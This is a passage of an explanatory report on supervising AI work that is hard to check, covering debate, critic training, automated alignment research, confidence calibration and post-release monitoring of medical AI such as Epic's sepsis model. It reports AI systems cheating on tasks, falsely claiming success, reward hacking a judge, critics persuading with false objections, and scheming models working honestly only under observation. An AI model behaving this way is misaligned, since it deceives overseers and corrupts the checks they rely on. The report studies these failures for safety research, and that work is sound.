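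Training on reviewers' ratings can leave in the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI can also make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers may not look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an AI researcher names a file "scheming_test", which could reveal to the system that it is being tested. Later experiments have corrected many errors of judgement in physics, but here the release itself may be what exposes an error.

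The paper cites developers' own reports of misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. But people could tell that this work was misleading, so these rates don't measure how often errors go unnoticed.

Combining correct findings is hard because they often rest on the same assumptions. Suppose the company starts with even odds that the system is safe and has ten findings, each twice as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the findings are independent, each one doubles the odds, so all ten raise them to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If all ten rest on one assumption and are either all right or all wrong, they count as a single finding, and the odds are only 2 to 1.

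Real evidence will often lie in between. Suppose the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false. The ten findings are independent if it is true, but if it is false, an unsafe system would be as likely as a safe one to produce all ten.

| Relationship between the ten findings | Odds that the system is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 10% chance that a shared assumption is false | About 10 to 1 | 9% |
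| All ten amount to one finding | 2 to 1 | 33% |

In the middle case, another hundred findings of the same kind could not raise the odds above 10 to 1, so the company would do better to test the assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. Copies of one model share their training, so research by AI is likely to overlap more than research by people. The company could ask an AI to pick a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but it would then depend on the AI's judgement.

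### How debate is supposed to help

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue in front of a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. Irving is also one of Bowkis's co-authors. For the release decision, a debate could work like this:

1. One debater argues that the new system is safe, and the other argues that it isn't.
2. Each reads the other's arguments and points out their faults.
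3. The judge picks a winner.
4. Training makes the winning arguments more likely and the losing ones less likely.

The proposal assumes that exposing a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If that is true, training should favour honest arguments, even when the judge couldn't have found the flaws alone.

A full safety argument may be too long for any judge to check. In the recursive version of debate, the first debater splits the argument into smaller claims and the second challenges one of them. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to settle.

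However, the first debater can split an argument into claims so that one is false but neither debater can work out which. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. If there are 100 claims, an opponent who challenges one at random will find the false one 1% of the time.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the opponent, or *estimator*, give each claim a probability instead of finding the false one. An estimator that knows one claim in 100 is false, but not which, can give each claim 99%. In a simple version of the problem, if the first debater hides an error again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims. With 100 claims, that is one in 10,000. This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and it doesn't show that trained language models would behave this way.

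### Does debate make judges more accurate?

In several early experiments, debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped the judge, but helped less when the judge could read the story too. This suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding the relevant passages. Debate may therefore help less when a company deciding on a release already has all the test results and needs help understanding them.

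Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden information. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's accuracy score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions.

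In the two combinations where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the work less often when it had a critic, and tended to repeat the critic's objections without testing them. Extra rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. Five combinations are too few to support a general rule, but before relying on a critic, a company could test whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and whether the judge still checks the work.

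In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of people who chose the correct claim out of two from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser that argued for the correct claim in some sessions and the wrong one in others made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

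Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so debate still left people wrong about many claims. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3%. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. This inconsistency is a problem for training, which would have to rely on AI judges because people can't judge the thousands of debates it would need.

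### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a judge's verdicts as training rewards, rather than using debate only to advise the judge. They trained one model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight votes accepted it, for example, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

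Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with the answers.

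The two-point gain is small, but the greater stability could matter more. A developer who can't check the work can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so doesn't know when to stop training.

In early runs, the critic learned to win by writing at length, and the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. A word limit may be acceptable for a mathematics problem, but a sound objection to a safety argument could need much more space. The researchers expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with false objections.

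Kenton and colleagues could see all of this because they knew the correct answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions with no agreed answers, so it couldn't report how often the judges were right. The question of whether a new AI system is safe does have an answer, but a company that doesn't know the answer can't calculate its judges' accuracy either.

### Splitting the safety question into parts

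The company could also split the question into smaller ones without holding a debate. People or AI systems would answer each part, and someone would combine the answers. Some parts are easy to check, such as whether the researchers ran the test they describe. Others still need judgement. For example, researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people in order to study deception, and someone has to decide how much this reveals about systems that weren't trained to deceive.

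If that decision is wrong, any conclusion that depends on it is wrong too. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often the parts are easier to judge in safety research.

Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose a safety argument needs 100 claims to be true and each has a 99% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99%. If exactly one is false, as in an obfuscated argument, it is zero. Even someone who had the right probability for every claim couldn't tell from those probabilities which case applied.

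In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split up the work and listened to debates. But he points out that companies don't need to evaluate vastly superhuman research at first. Research by AI that is as good as the best human experts' work would already help, and it should be much easier to evaluate.

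### Training on work that people can check

Another approach is to train an AI on easier work that people can check and hope that what it learns carries over to harder work. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related idea, *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, mistakes included, and measured how much of the strong models' ability this brought out. Suppose a weak model gets 60% of questions right, and a strong one gets 80% after training on correct answers but 70% after training on the weak model's answers. Training on the weak model's answers has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%.

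Carlsmith describes how a developer could use transfer between checkable tasks to predict transfer to uncheckable ones. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, the developer can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success on level 2 would be some evidence that the model can also handle level 3. That evidence would be misleading if level 3 needed a different skill, or if a scheming model did honest work only where it expected people to check.

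A checkable task can also leave out the most important part of the real one. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI to design experiments that show whether a model is honest. Those designs are hard to grade, but a developer could instead train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, much as others have trained models to predict research results. If those tests don't measure honesty, the AI will only learn to predict the results of bad tests.

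### AI researchers and measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested how well AI can do safety research when it has scores to aim for. Teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a model with it and received scores on three to five tests, whose questions it could not see. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

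The best methods closed between 26% of the gap to a perfect score (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). For deception, the figure was 82%. But the agents were trying to raise these scores, so other measurements are better evidence that the models really behaved better:

| Check outside the agents' target scores | Result |
|---|---|
| An extra test that the agents didn't know about | Improvement on all ten failures |
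| The same method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The improvement remained |
| Open-ended conversations with an AI auditor | Improvement on almost every failure |
| Ability to follow instructions | A decline in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them |

Aiming for several tests at once was important. When the agents tried to improve only one, the gains didn't carry over.

Chen and colleagues' check for side effects missed the decline in following instructions. It used only 200 questions, so it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Each decline could be due to chance, but a decline in all ten cases is more worrying. The ten results aren't fully independent, though, because they use the same questions and several start from the same model. The auditor isn't fully independent of the agents either, since it was another Claude model and may miss some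 of the same problems.

The researchers caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. No cheating attempt became one of the study's reported methods, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people had proposed methods. The agents had an advantage because they could learn from about 150 attempts on each failure, while the people submitted ideas without seeing any results.

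In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best method had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for plans to use one generation of AI to help make the next one safe. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the audit score that the researchers report, so the 65% isn't an independent check.

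Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. In their study, people had already chosen the ten failures to look for and checked that the tests measured them. A company deciding on a release also has to consider dangers nobody has written a test for.

### How much will carry over?

In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive says he expects training on a wide range of checkable tasks to carry over to tasks that nobody can check. He compares this with early language models. Models trained on a narrow set of texts did poorly on other kinds of writing, and training on text from across the internet largely fixed this. He expects the same with reinforcement learning, and reports "substantial generalization" already. His remaining doubt is about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

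Amodei doesn't give measurements in the interview. Good performance on an unverifiable task also isn't always evidence of transfer, because models can learn some of these tasks, such as writing, from human ratings.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects less transfer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates how little a model can learn from a long task that it simply passes or fails. If the model has a 50% chance of passing, the result provides one bit of information, the same as a coin toss. The attempt may take more than a million *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write. By contrast, a model learning to predict ordinary text can learn from every token. These figures make it less likely that reinforcement learning can repeat the history Amodei describes, though even a small amount of learning could improve a habit that is useful for many tasks.

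Jan Leike of Anthropic concedes in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that his team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, but he doesn't think this has to prevent AI from doing safety research. He expects people to be able to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher and to keep checking its important results. He also thinks most of the fuzzy judgements along the way matter little. An AI that is bad at choosing promising ideas can try many of them and repeat the best experiments to make sure the results are real.

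Repeating an experiment would correct for luck but not for an assumption shared by every repetition. It can also be hard to know in advance which judgements matter. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine search for bad behaviour involves choosing what to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret the results. A poor choice could affect the final safety decision even if it seemed unimportant at the time.

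Carlsmith thinks AI could safely do this research if people can evaluate the work, can either prevent scheming or safely get good work from AI that schemes, and have enough time, data and computing power. He is most hopeful about research that experiments or mathematics can check. He proposes using AI to do a great deal of it, including research on better ways to evaluate everything else. Chen and colleagues' results support using AI for research that can be checked, but nobody has yet shown that this will produce better ways to evaluate the rest.

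### Experiments that could settle the disagreement

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing these methods on tasks that experts can mark but novices can't. The novices would stand in for people supervising a more capable AI, and the experts' answers would show whether debate or splitting up the question had helped the novices.

The same tasks could test transfer. A developer could train a model only on work that novices can mark, then ask experts to mark its attempts at harder work. Amodei's view would look stronger if adding more kinds of easy task to the training kept improving those attempts, and Ord's would look stronger if the model improved only on tasks similar to the ones it trained on.

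To test Leike's view, one team could hide errors in a collection of research papers and another could search for them with AI help. If he is right, the searchers should find most of the errors that would change the overall conclusion. Researchers could also give a model the notes and code from partway through a real project that ended after the model's training, then compare its decisions with what the project eventually found.

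Forecasts of related events could show whether a model combines evidence properly. Suppose ten borrowers each have a 10% chance of defaulting. If their risks are independent, the chance that all ten default is one in ten billion. If they all work at the same factory and would default only if it closed, the chance is 10%. A model that can't distinguish these two cases shouldn't be used to combine the evidence for a release decision.

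## How should AI work be used while its outcome is still unknown?

A battery company asks an AI model for a new electrolyte, the material that carries charge inside a cell. The model recommends recipes in January, but nobody will know until December whether cells made with them last. Meanwhile, the company has to decide whether to accept each recommendation, wait for more evidence or pay an expert to check it. The company also needs to keep the information that will let it learn from the results.

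### What to write down at the start

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Cells made with recipe 14 will keep at least 80% of their capacity after nine months of constant use |
| Stated probability | 70% |
| Evidence seen | The papers and test data in the prompt, and the version of the model |
| Expected date of resolution | 1 December 2027 |
| Who will check | The head of the testing laboratory, or her deputy |

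The claim has to be precise, because nobody can score a forecast that the electrolyte "looks promising". The company should record the probability before any results arrive, just as the Diagnosis Learning Cycle would record doctors' confidence when they make a diagnosis. The list of evidence lets a reviewer tell whether the model overlooked something or was unlucky. Without a date and a named person, a missing result can be mistaken for a success, as happens when a doctor never hears from a patient again.

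The company should also record what it did with the recommendation. If engineers change the recipe in April, the December result no longer tests the original claim.

### Accept, wait or ask an expert

Suppose a company would lose $10,000 by acting on a wrong AI recommendation, and an expert who charges $500 would catch any error. If the recommendation has a 90% chance of being right, accepting it unchecked has an expected loss of $1,000, so the expert is worth paying. At 98%, the expected loss is $200, which is less than the expert's fee. The two costs are equal at 95%, so the company should accept recommendations above that level and send the rest to the expert.

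The cutoff depends on how good the expert is. An expert who catches 60% of errors is worth $500 only if the chance of an error is above 8.3%, so the cutoff falls to about 92%. Waiting is better when a cheap test will soon settle the matter and the delay costs less than the expert.

All of this assumes that the stated probabilities are accurate. If recommendations rated 98% likely to be right are right only 85% of the time, the company accepts them all unchecked, at an expected loss of $1,500 each. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes this problem in systems that route answers by confidence, where the filter misses the confident errors it was meant to catch.

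### How reliable is a model's confidence?

Training that rewards only right answers does not encourage a model to express uncertainty, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a confident right answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way and tested it on competition mathematics. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became overconfident even in its wrong answers.

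*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. Chandak and colleagues used the same formula to reward both accuracy and calibration in forecasts.

The log score would not work here because the model could raise its reward by giving answers it knew were wrong. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

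The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several passages, with some of those passages removed. They also tested it on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
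| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone reduced calibration error on familiar questions, where accuracy rose sharply, but increased it on unfamiliar ones. Training with the combined reward gave much lower calibration error on both. However, an error of 0.21 is still far too large for a company that needs to distinguish 95% from 85%.

A well-calibrated model can still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, like the forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain every morning. The company would then have to send most of its work to the expert. Given one right answer and one wrong one from the familiar set, the model trained only for correctness was more confident in the right answer half the time, no better than chance. The combined reward raised this to 69%.

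Later work found further problems with stated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that on programming tasks, models mostly state the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers, even after calibration training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model can state different confidence in answers that mean the same thing, so whether an expert sees a recommendation may depend on chance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) improved calibration across 16 benchmarks by teaching models to use a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that some rewards tend to make models overconfident and others underconfident.

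Findings about small open models may not hold for the largest commercial ones. AI systems now match professional forecasters on public events, which would be difficult if their probabilities were badly calibrated. But when the models in *SciPredict* predicted laboratory results, they were about as accurate when they were confident as when they were not. A company therefore needs to measure calibration on its own kind of work. If 170 of 200 resolved recommendations with a stated confidence above 95% were right, it should give the next such recommendation about an 85% chance of being right.

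### How doctors act before they know

Doctors often choose *watchful waiting*, which means delaying treatment while they check for changes. A doctor who finds a small spot on a lung scan may order another scan in a few months and operate only if the spot grows. This works when waiting does little harm and the next check will reveal a problem while doctors can still treat it. Watchful waiting would be a poor way to handle suspected meningitis, which can kill within hours.

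A doctor can also tell the patient which symptoms to come back for. The doctor might tell someone sent home with a diagnosis of back strain to return at once if they develop a fever, weak legs or trouble urinating, because these can be signs of an abscess beside the spinal cord. The doctor has decided in advance what evidence would overturn the diagnosis. But the plan depends on the patient noticing the symptoms and acting on them.

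Hospitals have a harder time with test results that arrive after a patient goes home. *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (2005) followed 2,644 patients at two hospitals, and 41% left with test results still pending. Of the 2,033 late results, 191 might have required action. The researchers asked doctors about many of these and received answers on 105. The doctors hadn't known about 65 of those results and agreed that eight of the 65 needed urgent action. The study couldn't determine whether the missed results harmed anyone.

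Hospital discharge summaries often don't mention that a test result is still due. *Adequacy of Hospital Discharge Summaries in Documenting Tests with Pending Results* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2009) examined the records of 696 patients with pending tests. The summaries mentioned only 16% of those tests, according to the weekly safety bulletin from Patient Safety Solutions. Hospitals also often send late results to a doctor who is off duty for a long time or never returns, according to the same bulletin. The battery company's record names a deputy to avoid this problem.

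One hospital discovered a problem with how it handled test results after discharge when a child returned with a severe infection and needed intensive care. The discharging team hadn't known about a urine test, and nobody followed up the positive result. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* reports that the hospital's staff took an average of 8.4 days to mark a result as dealt with, with department averages ranging from 0.4 to 44 days. It also cites a review in which 20% to 61% of results for discharged patients received no follow-up.

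*Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* found evidence that training and checklists make discharge summaries more complete, and that automatic emails make doctors more aware of late results. Both are early steps in follow-up, and a doctor who reads the email may still not call the patient.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis can kill quickly, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation in 2021.

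An evaluation of Epic's sepsis prediction model covered 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. In comparisons between a patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher score only 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict the cases doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a different definition and ignored alerts that came after a doctor had acted. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level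 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that in outside evaluations this ranking measure ranged from 47%, which is worse than guessing, to 83%.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time and did better than the first version in all four systems.

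It still raised many false alarms. With the cutoff set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. That cutoff ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. The study didn't test whether the model saved lives. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals in 95 organisations used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

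### When alerts change the outcome

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's alerts can affect the results used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help make its own prediction count as correct. The researchers think this had little effect, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the new version arrived.

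Successful treatment makes a model's alerts look less accurate than they were. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. If doctors save 20 of those 40, only 20% of the alerts appear to have been right, though 40% were. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was off by about 65%.

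Their correction adds back the harm that treatment prevented. In the example, the model flagged a tenth of the patients, and its alerts reduced bad outcomes by 20 per 1,000 patients, or 0.02. The corrected share is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%. The method recovered the right figures in simulations, but it needs a trustworthy estimate of how well the treatment works. A hospital could avoid needing that estimate by hiding the alerts for some patients at random, but this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts.

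### Monitoring after release in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,357 AI devices by December 2025. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found evaluations of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three. Hospitals don't reliably make up for the missing evaluations. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for declining performance.

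The FDA has not finished its guidance on monitoring AI devices. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get planned updates approved in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that these recommendations are not binding. The broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency aims to finish it in the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after release.

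In December 2026 ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the project will analyse 12 months of data and recruit hospitals until March 2027, so hospitals shouldn't expect results soon. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker has more immediate advice for buyers, which is to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

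### Estimating accuracy before the results arrive

A hospital that installs an X-ray model might wait months for confirmed diagnoses. Until then, it could estimate the model's accuracy from how much the model's average confidence differs from its average at a previous hospital. If the model was right 90% of the time at the old hospital, and its average confidence is 8 points lower at the new one, the simplest version of this method predicts an accuracy of 82%. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) proposes this as an alternative to using average confidence directly, which it found tends to be higher than accuracy on new kinds of data.

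*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses a confidence cutoff instead. Suppose the model was right on 800 of 1,000 old cases. The hospital finds the cutoff that the model's confidence exceeded on 800 of the 1,000 cases, say 0.7. If the model's confidence exceeds 0.7 on 65% of the new cases, its estimated accuracy on them is 65%.

The paper also proves that no such method can work in general without assumptions about the model or how the data have changed. These methods can work when new cases look unfamiliar and the model's confidence falls, but they fail when the cases look the same and the right answers have changed. For example, if a strain of bacteria becomes resistant to the usual antibiotic, patients' records may look the same as before. A model that recommends the antibiotic will then be just as confident, so estimates based on its confidence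 won't change even though its advice is getting worse. Only outcomes can reveal the change, so the hospital should follow up a random sample of cases as quickly as it can.

### A schedule for the battery company

Suppose the model proposes 200 recipes and the company can test 40. The company picks the 30 that the model ranks highest and 10 at random from the rest, so that it can also learn about recipes it would normally reject. The cells start running on 1 March.

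| Date in 2027 | Check | Condition for changing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| January | An expert reruns five of the model's calculations | An error that affects the ranking sends every choice to the expert |
| March | The laboratory confirms that it made each mixture correctly | It remakes any faulty mixture before testing starts |
| June | The laboratory measures capacity after three months | If 12 or fewer of the top 30 pass, the company stops accepting recommendations without review |
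| September | A second laboratory remakes the three best recipes and repeats the short tests | If the results differ, the company cancels any equipment order for those recipes |
| December | The laboratory measures the final capacity of all 40 | The company abandons any recipe below 80% and resets its confidence cutoff |

The June condition comes from the model's own forecasts. If the model gave each of the top 30 recipes a 60% chance of passing the three-month test, about 18 should pass. If the recipes succeed or fail independently, the chance of 12 or fewer passing is only about 2%. But if many of them share an ingredient, one bad batch of it could cause most of the failures, so the company should check for that before blaming the model's forecasts.

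Three months of good results are only a surrogate for how long a cell will last, because some cells lose capacity slowly for months and then fail suddenly. The laboratory should therefore keep every cell running until December, including those that did badly in June. Otherwise, it won't learn whether the June test rejected recipes that would have lasted.

In September the company has to decide whether to order production equipment before the final results arrive. Suppose ordering early gains $1 million if the recipe works and loses $4 million if it doesn't. The company should order only if the chance of success is above 80%. At 70%, it would lose $500,000 on average. If the supplier agrees to a partial refund that limits the loss to $1 million, the order would gain $400,000 on average at that same 70%. The head of the testing laboratory should be able to cancel the order without permission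 from the team that chose the recipe.

By December the developer will probably have released a newer model. If the company has kept its results private, it can test that model on the evidence it saved in January and score the forecasts the same day.
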